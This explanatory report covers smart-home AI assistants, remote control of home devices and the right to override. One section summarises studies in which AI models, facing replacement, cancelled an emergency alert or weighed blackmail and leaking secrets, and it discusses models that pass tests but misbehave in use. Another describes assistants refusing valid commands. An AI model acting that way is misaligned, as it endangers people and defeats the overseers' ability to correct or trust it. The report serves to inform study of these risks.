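An assistant that runs a house also has to cope when equipment fails. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six models on mixed requests from HomeBench and on new failure scenarios covering ten kinds of trouble, including power failure, conflicting sensor readings, loss of cloud services, software updates that must be reversed, and danger to life. The study tested each model in four setups, including one with improved instructions and one with a loop in which the model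 could act, observe the result and try again. The table gives each model's best F1 score on each test.

| Model | Mixed HomeBench requests | Failure scenarios, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 89.9% | 48.6% ± 10.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.6% | 47.1% ± 10.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.2% | 45.0% ± 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.4% | 46.6% ± 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.4% | 41.6% ± 8.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.7% | 41.2% ± 7.5 |

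No model reached 49% on the failure scenarios, but the test is too small and too unusual to be a strong reason for keeping language models away from emergencies. Claude Opus 4.7, another language model, wrote the cases, and the researchers checked them by hand. The scores come from only 25 of these cases. If the ten kinds of trouble were equally common, only two or three of the 25 would have involved danger to life.

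It is also odd that the weak models did nearly as well as the strong ones on failures. Gemma 2 was only about seven points behind Grok there, but more than 50 behind on ordinary requests. Perhaps each case has a few obvious steps that any model gets right, plus details of the reference answer that no model could guess. There may be several sensible responses to a power cut, and a score based on one reference answer would count some as wrong. A score of 48.6% therefore doesn't mean that the model would mishandle half of all emergencies.

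Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that the models did better on failures when they could work in a loop, but the differences are much smaller than the margins of error, and DeepSeek-R1 did better with one kind of loop and worse with another. The researchers also connected their agents to a live home system with some real equipment, such as a smart light, but left out all critical devices. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so newer ones might do better. The study does not show that an assistant can be trusted with the heat pump during a power cut.

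A model can respond to a failure only after something detects it. In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models records of simulated and real homes and asked whether anything was wrong. The problems included a heater running against an air conditioner, a door left unlocked while the residents were out, and a humidifier that ran while the air got drier. When the models saw only a snapshot of the home, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro had the best F1 score, 79.3%. GPT-5 scored almost the same and wrongly flagged only 5.5% of normal homes. At that rate, an assistant that checked the house every hour could still raise more than one false warning a day.

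The models did worse with records of events over time, which are needed to spot a tap that has run for hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score, 67.6%, but it flagged 78.2% of normal records as faulty. Half of the records in the test contained a problem, so a program that called every record faulty would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 66.7%, only 0.9 percentage points lower than Gemini's.

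### Gemini for Home and Alexa+ in use

Tests in simulated homes can't measure how often commercial assistants fail in real ones, because Google and Amazon add their own software around the model. Public evidence about these products consists mostly of complaints and lists of fixes. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) describes a user who asked Gemini for Home to play white noise in January 2026. Gemini replied that it could only broadcast messages, then played the sound after some encouragement. The article also mentions an Alexa+ user who received a sarcastic reply after the assistant detected a command that the user hadn't given.

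Google has since worked on these faults. On 12 November 2026, Keverenge reported in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* that an update should make Gemini better at complex commands and less likely to refuse without good reason. The update also fixed rare cases where Gemini had not actually set a sleep timer, which stops music or video after a chosen time. This fault resembles the silent scheduling failures in Seo and colleagues' simulator. A film that plays all night is only an annoyance, but if the same thing happened to a command to turn the heating back on at five in the morning, the family would wake up cold.

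A company could reduce complaints about refusals by making its assistant readier to act, but some of the extra actions would be wrong. In HomeBench, GPT-4o without examples correctly rejected 79% of single invalid commands but carried out only 47% of valid ones. DeepSeek-V3 carried out 71% of the valid commands but rejected only 39% of the invalid ones. Gemini avoids some of this trade-off by asking clarifying questions.

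A repair shows that a fault existed and that the company took it seriously enough to fix, but not how many homes had the fault or still have it. The updates also reach users gradually, so two neighbours with the same speaker may have assistants that behave differently.

### Guests, carers and cleaners

The benchmarks mostly count a response as correct if it does what the speaker wanted, with little testing of how it affects anyone else in the house. A HomeBench task consists of a request and a description of the devices, with no information about who is speaking. Trail keeps separate memories for different users, but the tests of its memory included only one user per home, so they can't show whether the system would apply one resident's usual temperature when another asks for hers.

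Guests and domestic workers make the problem harder. Suppose a cleaner finishing work in the example house tells the kitchen speaker to turn everything off, meaning the lights and the radio. A model that took her literally would also turn off the heat pump while the mother was asleep, and a benchmark might score this as perfect. A carer who comes every morning may have a better reason to raise the temperature than the account holder has to keep it low, but the assistant may not recognise her voice or have information about why she is there.

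Commands can also affect visitors. A babysitter may not know that the husband can ask his assistant to start a camera in the room where she is sitting. Higher accuracy would not protect her, since the assistant would be doing what he asked. Testing for this would require tasks that specify who is present and who may give which orders, and a score that counts harm to people other than the speaker.

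### Would a model act against the household on its own initiative?

The failures described so far have ordinary explanations. GPT-4.1 was asked to heat the kitchen and ran a heat pump in another room, a mistake that doesn't require a secret aim. Even behaviour that looks like evasion can come from trying to follow instructions. When Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez asked their agent for information from a restricted part of the home system, the agent tried to get it with the tools it was allowed to use, and failed.

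The household benchmarks compare a model's answers with the right answers. They were not built to detect a model with an aim of its own, which could pass every task and still behave differently in a situation the tasks didn't cover. To study this behaviour, researchers create a conflict between the model and the people it works for.

The best-known study of whether language models can be trusted to act on their own is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. It tested models as office agents in invented companies. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a dangerous room, and some models cancelled the automatic alert that would have brought help. A home assistant that controls the alarms could have the same power over a resident who has fallen.

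The researchers used a highly artificial set-up in which they invented the conflict, gave the model a reason to get rid of the executive, and made a lethal action available to it. The experiment shows that a model can choose a deadly action under those conditions. The share of runs in which it did so is not an estimate of how often an assistant would silence an alarm in a house, where it would rarely have anything to gain.

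Later models have behaved better in at least some of these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two others from the same set, in which a model could blackmail an executive or leak company secrets. The researchers saw no harmful action in 48 runs across four models. Some of the answers about blackmail were incomplete, but the models were refusing up to the point where those answers stopped.

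This is only somewhat reassuring. Each model had just 12 runs, and a model that did harm in one run out of five would still have about a 7% chance of getting through 12 runs without doing any. The scenarios had also been public for some time, so newer models may have seen descriptions of them in training. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public tests. The repeat did not include the emergency alert, so it gives no direct evidence about whether a model would cancel one.

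*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that testing before release can never detect the most worrying kind of model, one that behaves well in every test and badly in use. This is true by definition, because a model that failed a test would not be of that kind. The argument is a good reason to keep checking an assistant after it is installed in people's homes, though it does not show that such models exist.

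### How worried should a household be?

The best argument for alarm starts with the number of requests. If ten million homes each made ten requests a day, an assistant that did something harmful on its own initiative once in a billion requests would do so about every ten days. Even an experiment with a few thousand runs could not rule out a rate that low. Companies are also giving assistants lasting powers, such as creating rules that run when nobody is watching, and Anthropic's experiment shows that at least some models have been capable of choosing a lethal action. Families have no practical way to examine the model themselves.

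However, a home assistant usually receives short requests about lamps and temperatures. It has no rival to remove and seldom has to choose between its instructions and its own survival. It would also need a command that could cause harm to hurt someone deliberately, and its makers can limit which commands it has. Ordinary mistakes happen far more often than one time in a billion. The best model in SMH-Bench failed about 15% of its tasks, and a mistaken command to the heat pump chills the mother's room as much as a malicious one.

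The case against alarm is stronger for today's assistants, because it rests on failures that researchers have measured in household tasks. It would weaken if assistants could change their own rules and worked for weeks towards broad goals, such as keeping the family's energy bills down. A model in that position might treat a resident who keeps turning up the heating as an obstacle, which is closer to the conflict in Anthropic's office.

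A suspicious incident in a real home would be difficult to interpret. If a camera kept switching itself back on, an investigator would first have to rule out a forgotten routine, a command from another account, an order from the manufacturer and instructions hidden in an email. The investigator would need a record of what the model had read, which commands it had sent and how the devices had responded. Even with a complete record of one night, the investigator might not be able to tell whether the model was pursuing an aim or repeatedly misunderstanding what it was meant to do. The evidence of an aim would be stronger if the model had been clearly told to leave the camera off and found another way to switch it on when the first way stopped working.

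## What can manufacturers and electricity companies do to a home from a distance?

A manufacturer or electricity company can turn down a household's heating, empty its battery or stop its solar panels without sending anyone to the house. The household has usually agreed to this in the terms it accepted. The best-documented failures came from a faulty update, a data centre breakdown, a commercial dispute and the slow retirement of old equipment. Governments worry more that a hostile state could use this remote access to disrupt many homes at once, and in 2026 both the US and the EU restricted foreign-made solar inverters. The public case for those restrictions is based on what the equipment would make possible, not on a documented attack through household inverters.

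### How an outside order reaches the house

A software update replaces some or all of the program that runs a device, so it can change anything the program controls, including how the device responds to its own dial. A cloud command, like those from the husband's heating app, changes a setting but not the program. When a company suspends an account, its servers stop accepting the household's commands, but the company sends nothing to the devices. A grid signal indicates when devices should use more or less electricity, and may travel through the maker's cloud or over a separate radio or meter network.

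| Channel | What it could change in the example house | What a resident could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | How the thermostat, battery or lock behaves in every situation | Very little if the update also breaks the manual controls |
| Cloud command | The target temperature, the battery's charge or the panels' output | Change it back by hand, until the next command |
| Account suspension | App and voice control of every device linked to the husband's account | Use dials, switches and keys |
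| Grid signal | The heating for an hour or two, or when the battery charges | Override it, unless the programme locks the thermostat in a grid emergency |

Disconnecting a device from the internet blocks most of these channels, but it also blocks updates that fix faults and security holes. Staying offline reportedly kept some households' inverters running in 2024, but in 2025 it would have left other households with a charged battery that could catch fire.

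### A bad update and a failed data centre

In December 2015, Nest sent a software update to customers' thermostats. Some later stopped responding, lost control of the heating and drained their batteries, according to The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016). Nest co-founder Matt Rogers said the bug took about two weeks to appear. A company testing such an update in a few hundred homes for a week would therefore have missed the problem.

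The Eclectic Light Company's *IoT* (2016) reports that the fault could affect all three generations of the Nest thermostat, and that Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of users. The percentage doesn't show how many homes had gone cold. If a million households had the thermostat, the remaining 0.5% would be 5,000 homes. Higginbotham's *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* (2016) describes one affected customer as among "a select few".

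Nest was at fault. Residents could only follow a long series of repair steps or wait for a corrective update, which the company was sending out automatically by 18 January, according to eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016). Neither would help someone who was away. HotHardware's *Nest Thermostats Knocked Offline During Dead of Winter Due to Software Bug* describes one user who had moved out of a house a few weeks before completing its sale and reported that the pipes froze overnight.

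A device can also fail while its own software is working normally. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted services around the world from about 3:11 a.m. US Eastern time. Amazon blamed its domain name system, which converts web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Users reported that Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Amazon said its services were back to normal about fifteen hours after the disruption began. The number of homes affected is unknown, because the outage-tracking website that collected the complaints counts reports rather than households.

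The outage also disabled the controls of internet-connected beds made by Eight Sleep. Some stayed at maximum heat and others got stuck in a sitting position, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. The beds' temperature buttons needed an internet connection to work, according to aggregoctt's *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*, a reposted article. One user kept tapping to cool the bed in the middle of the night and only found out in the morning why nothing had happened, while another user unplugged hers.

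Amazon caused the outage, but the bed's designers had made a button on the bed depend on a distant server. Keeping the last setting can be a reasonable fallback for a thermostat at 20 °C, but it is a poor one for a mattress at full heat, particularly if the person on it is too frail to get up and reach the plug.

### Devices that companies switched off

In November 2024, some solar inverters in the US stopped working and displayed an error message. The disabled units contained hardware and software from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer that also supplies the American brand Sol-Ark. A house gets no power from its solar panels when its inverter isn't working.

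Deye and Sol-Ark gave different accounts. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that only "a few inverters" had displayed a message, all of them in the US, and that it had not controlled them remotely. According to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, Sol-Ark said that the disabled units were Deye inverters it had not supplied, and that it had no control over Deye's actions. BornCity also reports that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would keep working.

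Both statements could be true. A program already installed in the inverters might have checked where a unit was sold or who sold it, and locked it without anyone at Deye sending a command that week. Either way, the owners would have lost their solar power. The cause appears to have been a dispute over sales channels that didn't involve them. Sol-Ark offered them equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of 2024, but owners who accepted still had to pay to replace equipment that had been working.

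In 2025, Tesla remotely discharged some of its Powerwall 2 home batteries to prevent fires. Cells from an outside supplier could overheat, and had caused smoke, occasional flames and minor property damage. Tesla recalled affected batteries in Australia in September and about 10,500 in the US in November. It discharged those that were online, according to the official US recall notice, CPSC's *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems*. ESS News' *Tesla recalls 10,500 Powerwall 2 battery systems in US following safety incidents* (2025) reports that Tesla had discharged nearly all of the affected US units by the time it announced the recall, and that technicians were dealing with the rest. Tesla is replacing the batteries for free.

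The battery cells were at fault in this case, and discharging them remotely was probably the right decision, since sending technicians to 10,500 homes would have left families with a fire risk for much longer. But an empty battery can't power a home during a power cut. A full Powerwall 2 holds 13.5 kWh, enough to run the example house's heat pump at 2 kW for nearly seven hours. A household that relies on its battery for medical equipment needs a warning before the company empties it. The recall notice told owners to make sure their batteries were online, whereas an owner of one of the disputed Deye inverters would have been better off disconnecting it.

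In Britain, electricity companies have controlled some household heating remotely since the 1980s. A radio signal tells some meters when to switch on storage heaters and hot water, usually at night, when electricity is cheaper. The equipment behind this radio teleswitch service is reaching the end of its life, and the industry planned to switch off the signal on 30 June 2025. Without a new meter, a home's heating could stop, stay on all the time or come on at odd hours, according to Cheshire West and Chester Council's *Important update for homes with Radio Teleswitch Service meters*.

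Electricity suppliers did not replace the radio teleswitch meters in time. Britain had more than 600,000 of them in January 2025, and 314,935 were still in use on 30 May, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025). Ministers then called off the general switch-off and started with a very small number of homes and businesses in selected areas, according to the government press release *Government steps in to protect consumers with old energy meters*. By January 2026, fewer than 154,000 meters remained, according to Ofgem's *Radio Teleswitch (RTS) policy consultation decision and update on phase out* (2026). Before the original deadline, suppliers were therefore removing more than 50,000 meters a month, but afterwards they removed only a little over 20,000 a month. The remaining homes may have been harder to reach, or the suppliers may have felt less pressure.

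In the statement, the minister blamed years of slow replacement by the industry. The design also contributed, because hundreds of thousands of heating systems depended on one national signal and some had no safe default if the signal stopped. Residents could book a new meter but needed the supplier to install it. Ofgem, the energy regulator, now monitors suppliers during each local switch-off so that they restore any lost heating quickly and urgently help people who may be vulnerable.

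### Could a hostile company or state control solar inverters?

Inverter makers have ordinary reasons for remote access. Világgazdaság's *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026) explains that inverters exchange data continuously and that their makers can monitor them, change their settings and update their software through the cloud. In a notice about a security fault in its small inverters, Deye tells owners that its support team can install the fix remotely if they send the serial number. The same access could be used to switch the inverter off.

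Security researchers have shown that outsiders could gain similar control. In 2024, the security company Bitdefender found flaws in the cloud services of Deye and of Solarman, whose platform manages solar equipment. An attacker could have taken over any Solarman account and changed inverter settings, according to Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Vulnerabilities in Solarman and Deye Solar Systems* (2024). The companies fixed the flaws within about two months of being notified.

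In 2025, the security company Forescout published *SUN:DOWN*, which described 46 new flaws in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. SMA is German, so avoiding Chinese brands would not have ruled out every flaw. An advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)*, describes another serious weakness in certain EG4 inverters. They could download new software without checking it for tampering, which could let an attacker install a malicious version.

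These findings concern capability, and the public evidence for allegations of intent is much weaker. Most of it goes back to a Reuters report of May 2025. Two unnamed people told Reuters that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One said some batteries also contained such devices, including cellular radios. According to the version TechCentral published, Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had examined. In Schneier on Security's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources.

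A US highway agency later warned that undocumented cellular radios had turned up in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems. Slashdot's *US Warns Hidden Radios May Be Embedded In Solar-Powered Highway Infrastructure* says the warning, which Reuters saw, did not specify where the products came from. The warning gives the original report some official support, but doesn't show who installed the radios or why. A factory might use one circuit board in several models and leave in a radio that only one of them needs. An undocumented radio is a security problem even if it is there for an innocent reason, because it may offer a way around the firewall that an electricity company uses to block outside connections.

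A hidden radio would matter less in the example house, because its inverter already exchanges data with its maker over the family's broadband. The maker could use that connection to switch the inverter off. The important questions for a household are which commands the maker can send and whether the inverter would reject a dangerous one.

### Where the restrictions stand in late 2026

The US has restricted sales of new equipment. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-produced power inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk (FCC, 2026). Companies generally can't import or sell listed products in the US, although exemptions are available through the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. The commission made significant changes to the entry on 20 August, according to Mayer Brown's *FCC Issues Updates to Covered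 List Entry on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026).

In April 2026, the European Commission instead adopted interim guidance against using EU money for projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers. In a statement quoted in pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026), a spokesperson cited "concrete risks that require immediate mitigation" but did not mention a particular attack. Világgazdaság reports that the guidance applies to companies under the jurisdiction or control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and that it also covers the equipment that connects batteries to the grid.

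The Commission rejected calls from investors and the renewable energy industry to delay the rule, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). The rule has applied to grid-connected projects since 1 November 2026 and will extend to off-grid installations in April 2027, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). The Commission has promised some exemptions, such as when the rule would delay a project by more than a year.

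A family can still install a Chinese inverter bought with its own money, since none of this is an import ban. The guidance mainly affects lending by the European Investment Bank and the European Investment Fund. In June, Abnett, Twidale and Chestney estimated in *Analysis-EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* that it could affect more than a fifth of new solar capacity. Far less capacity may be lost, since developers can buy from other suppliers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects total solar and storage installations to be 3% lower between 2027 and 2030, with most of the effect on large projects, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026).

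A broader law, a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act, is still under negotiation. The Commission's January 2026 proposal would have let it designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks and exclude suppliers with ties to them from essential infrastructure. Member states dropped that power in early December for fear of Chinese economic retaliation, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026). Regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban or remove dangerous equipment. This could take better account of what a supplier's products do, but regulators would have to examine many more suppliers.

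### When many devices switch at the same moment

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match continuously. This is easier when household devices run at different times, as they normally do. Suppose a million homes each have a 2 kW heat pump that runs a third of the time. Together they use about 667 MW on average, but if one command starts them all at once, demand jumps to 2,000 MW. The extra 1,333 MW is more than many large power stations produce. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls too far, generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage.

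*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated attacks that used hijacked air conditioners and water heaters to raise electricity demand suddenly. In a small test grid, a 30% rise made the generators disconnect. An attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters to cause this. In a model of Poland's grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1% overloaded some power lines. When those lines disconnected, their electricity shifted to other lines, which overloaded in turn, until the grid could no longer supply 86% of demand. This attack would take about 210,000 air conditioners, equivalent to one in 1.5% of Polish homes.

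Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) that protections in a real grid can stop such a chain of failures. They simulated a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, including how its protective equipment would respond to attacks. Attacks could split the grid or trigger controlled load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied. But the grid withstood a wide variety of attacks without a complete blackout.

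The reply is the better guide to whether a modern grid would collapse, because it includes equipment that grid operators have installed for such emergencies. It still covers only one grid, and a grid with less spare capacity might do worse. Load shedding is also much less reassuring to a household than to a grid operator. If the example house's district loses power on a January night, the mother's room gets cold even though the protection worked as intended.

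To disrupt a grid, an attacker would need to control high-power devices connected to it. At 10 watts each, the two million or so hijacked devices in the Kimwolf network would use only 20 MW, spread across many grids. Control of a popular brand of heat pump or water heater would be far more useful, as would control of a brand of inverter, since switching off inverters removes supply. Forescout estimated in 2025 that suddenly losing 4.5 GW could trigger load shedding on Europe's grid. That is less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity, but at 5 kW per roof it would take 900,000 houses at full output, so the attack would have to happen in strong sunshine.

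Thermostats can also synchronise demand without an attacker. *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (Lee and Zhang, 2022) found that thermostats which let homes cool overnight tend to restart the heating at similar times in the morning, which raises the daily peak. Many owners keep the default schedule, so a manufacturer's choice of a six o'clock start can affect a whole region. As more homes replace gas boilers with heat pumps, more of that morning peak will fall on the electricity grid. Demand response can have a similar effect when an event ends and every thermostat in the programme starts reheating its home.

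Random delays are a simple remedy. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, for example, require home car chargers to have a random delay, which is up to ten minutes by default. If devices start at random times over a period D and each runs for a time R, the largest share running at once is:

share running at the peak = 1 if R ≥ D, otherwise R / D

The table applies this to a million 2 kW heat pumps that would otherwise all start at six o'clock.

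| Longest random delay | Rise in demand | Peak if each runs for 20 minutes | Peak if each runs for 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 MW at once | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 10 minutes | 200 MW a minute | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 30 minutes | 67 MW a minute | 1,333 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 60 minutes | 33 MW a minute | 667 MW | 2,000 MW |

Even a ten-minute delay gives power stations and batteries time to respond. But it doesn't lower the peak when each heat pump runs for longer than the delay, as many would on a cold morning. Lowering that peak would require smaller overnight temperature drops, or start times spread over several hours. A delay also makes some homes warm up later than their residents asked. A manufacturer could avoid this by starting the heating at a random time before six instead of after it. The mother's room would then be warm when she got up, though the heating would use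 a little more electricity.

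## When should residents be able to override automated control?

Starting heat pumps at random times requires nothing of residents. An electricity shortage is more difficult to handle, because the company may turn the heating down just when the mother in the example house wants it up. People have argued for nearly two decades about whether she should be able to turn it back up. California proposed thermostats that residents could not override in a power emergency, and a Colorado company locked about 22,000 thermostats on a hot day. German law lets network operators limit the power that new heat pumps draw but guarantees a minimum supply.

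### Who should have the last word?

Some people believe that residents must always have the final say in their own homes. The Pacific Research Institute, an advocacy think tank, called barring customers from controlling their own devices "a severe infringement on liberty." Another argument is practical: residents have information the company lacks. The company may be able to read the temperature in the hall, but it can't tell that someone in a bedroom has pneumonia.

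Electricity companies reply that if too many households turn their equipment back up during a shortage, the grid operator may have to cut off whole districts. They argue that a temporary limit therefore also protects the people who object to it.

With safety devices, the resident may be the one making the mistake. People silence smoke alarms while cooking, and a family with no heating may be tempted to bypass the safety cut-out that keeps stopping the boiler. One argument for making these devices hard to override is that the person who silences an alarm is rarely the only one at risk. The Nest Protect recall shows the danger of making alarms too easy to silence, but a family may take down an alarm that it can't silence.

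A resident could consistently believe that no company should lock her thermostat and that she shouldn't be able to disable a gas cut-out herself, because the cut-out protects the people in the house and locking the thermostat mainly benefits people outside it.

### California's proposed thermostats

In November 2007, the California Energy Commission published a draft of its *2008 Building Energy Efficiency Standards* (2007). The draft would have required new buildings to have thermostats that could be controlled by radio signal in a power emergency. Electricity Forum's *State proposes to take control of home temps* quotes the clause, under which the signal could change the temperature "by any number of degrees" and customers could not change the setting until the emergency ended.

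State and utility spokespeople said that utilities would make exemptions for health and safety, but the draft included none. A family with an ill relative would have had to rely on that promise.

After public protests, the commission's staff proposed letting customers override the signal. The radio system would announce an emergency, and utilities could reset the thermostat if the customer did nothing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. New buildings would still have needed the device, ACHR News reported in *Contractors Cool to Utility Control of Thermostats*. ACHR News later reported that the commission then dropped the thermostats from the 2008 standards but still called them a valuable tool for reducing peak demand.

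The right to override was apparently not enough to make compulsory equipment acceptable. The commission's later specification, *Appendix JA5 Technical Specifications For Occupant Controlled Smart Thermostats*, covers a device with a more reassuring name.

### A locked afternoon in Colorado

Xcel Energy customers in Colorado who volunteered for its AC Rewards programme received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year afterwards. In return, Xcel could adjust their air conditioning. Customers could normally override the adjustment, but not in an "energy emergency", according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022).

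On 30 August 2022, with outdoor temperatures above 32 °C, Xcel locked 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the company blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy air conditioner use. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, said customers had agreed to give up some control. He called the event "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful to everybody.

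Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home and found the thermostat locked at about 26 °C. He told Denver7 that he had no idea this could happen, since he had been able to override similar messages before. It was the first lock in the programme's six years. Other customers reported on social media that their homes had got as hot as 31 °C, which could be dangerous for someone old or ill.

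Xcel's customers had formally consented, but it is easy to forget a clause that a company uses once in six years. A partner, lodger or elderly parent who never saw the sign-up screen is even less likely to know about it. A reminder each summer, stating the highest temperature the company might impose, would make the consent more meaningful.

### Germany's guaranteed minimum

Germany gives residents a minimum supply instead of an override. Since 2024, the company that runs the local power lines has been able to reduce the power going to certain household devices when its network is close to overloading. Stadtwerke Bamberg's *FAQ § 14a EnWG* (2025) lists these devices as private car chargers, heat pumps with their backup heaters, air conditioners and batteries. According to envelio, a supplier to network operators, the household is responsible for ensuring that its device carries out the reduction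 without delay.

The network operator must generally leave at least 4.2 kW available. Ohra Energie, a network operator, says the law rules out a complete shut-off. Verbraucherzentrale (2024), a consumer advice service, says 4.2 kW is enough to charge a car for about 50 km of driving in two hours, and that a household can use more if the extra comes from its own solar panels. Network operators may no longer refuse or delay connecting a heat pump or charger because of possible local overloads.

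Many heat pumps never need that much power. The German Energy Agency (dena, 2024) gives 5 to 16 kW of heat as the usual range for a single-family house. At 3 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity, a heat pump needs 1.7 to 5.3 kW of electricity to produce this. The example house needs only 2 kW at −10 °C, so the limit wouldn't affect its ordinary heating.

A larger house that needs the full 16 kW of heat at −10 °C would get 12.6 kW under the limit. If it cooled at the same rate as the example house, its temperature would fall from 20 °C to about 19.4 °C in two hours, compared with 17.1 °C if the heat pump stopped. But if the limit stayed in place for days, the house would cool towards 13.6 °C. A backup heater would supply less heat than the heat pump, since it produces only 1 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity and has to share the same 4.2 kW.

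A minimum supply therefore needs a time limit as well. A study published by vzbv (2022), the federation of German consumer organisations, criticised the draft rule for setting no daily limit on dimming. It remains unclear how often network operators have dimmed household devices since 2024, so the German case is better evidence of how to write a limit than of how one affects residents.

Sacramento's municipal electricity company always lets its customers override automated control. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, two of whom work for the company, describe its programme in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (2026). The programme had more than 28,000 participants in 2025.

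| | Colorado, 2022 | Sacramento, 2022–2025 | Germany, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Voluntary enrolment | Voluntary enrolment | Required by law for new devices; most older ones are exempt |
| Override | Yes, except in an emergency | Always | No |
| Duration | Hours, once in six years | Up to four hours, at most 15 times a summer | Temporary |
| Payment | $100, then $25 a year | Up to $50, then $25 a year or a special tariff | Lower grid fees |
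| Guaranteed minimum | None reported | The resident's own setting, by override | Generally 4.2 kW |

Colorado's customers had the weakest protection during the emergency because they had no override and no reported minimum. Germany sets its minimum in kilowatts, which suits a network operator protecting its cables. But someone who is ill needs a minimum indoor temperature, which 4.2 kW won't maintain in a draughty house on a very cold night.

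### What people do with an override

Residents often use overrides, even when there is no emergency. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) studied 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for a trial. They offered a random half of the households a free smart thermostat, and 73% of those had it installed. They then compared the two groups' energy use over 18 months in 2012 and 2013.

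Engineering estimates predicted that the thermostats would reduce electricity use by 1.3% and gas use by 4.0%. Instead, they reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically significant. The standard error for gas implies a 95% confidence interval from a 2.2% saving to a 5.6% increase, which excludes the predicted saving. The interval for electricity runs from a 3.9% saving to a 3.7% increase, so the predicted saving remains possible.

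Records from 372 of the thermostats suggest why the savings did not appear. Residents programmed sensible schedules but overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Households whose schedules matched the engineers' assumptions used 8% to 19% less gas than the comparison group. Brandon and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove causation, since careful households might have used less gas with any thermostat.

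An override isn't necessarily a mistake. Some households set the heating very low for the working day and turned it up whenever they got home, which is reasonable when people can't predict when they'll be back. The records also don't show who made each change. In the example house, an override could be the mother correcting a schedule that her son-in-law wrote for people who go out to work.

Fewer people override during demand response events, though the rates vary widely.

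| Study | Data | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) | 6,389 North American thermostats, summer 2019 | 12.9% |
| *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* (2022) | 403 thermostats in Southern California, 2019 | About 15% |
| NRECA's *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021) | A pilot by US electricity cooperatives | 13% in summer, 6% in winter |
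| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | Thermostats whose owners had donated their data | 35% |

Published override rates may understate how many people find the events uncomfortable. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that utilities remove customers who override often. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) found that past overriding helps to predict future overriding in a sample of about 5,000 households. A programme that drops these customers will therefore report lower override rates without making anyone more comfortable. It may also drop the households with the best reasons to override, such as those where somebody is ill at home all day.

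### What overrides cost the grid

The estimates of lost savings differ even more than the override rates. Sarran and colleagues found that overrides reduced the expected savings by a share of the same order as the 12.9% override rate. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* estimates that a 15% override rate halved the reduction in electricity used for cooling and lowered the programme's contribution to a reliable supply from 34% to 25% on a standard planning measure. The 2023 journal version is titled *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs*.

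A small share of households can cause a large loss if their air conditioners then work harder than usual to cool a hot house:

share of the reduction that remains = (1 − v) − v · k
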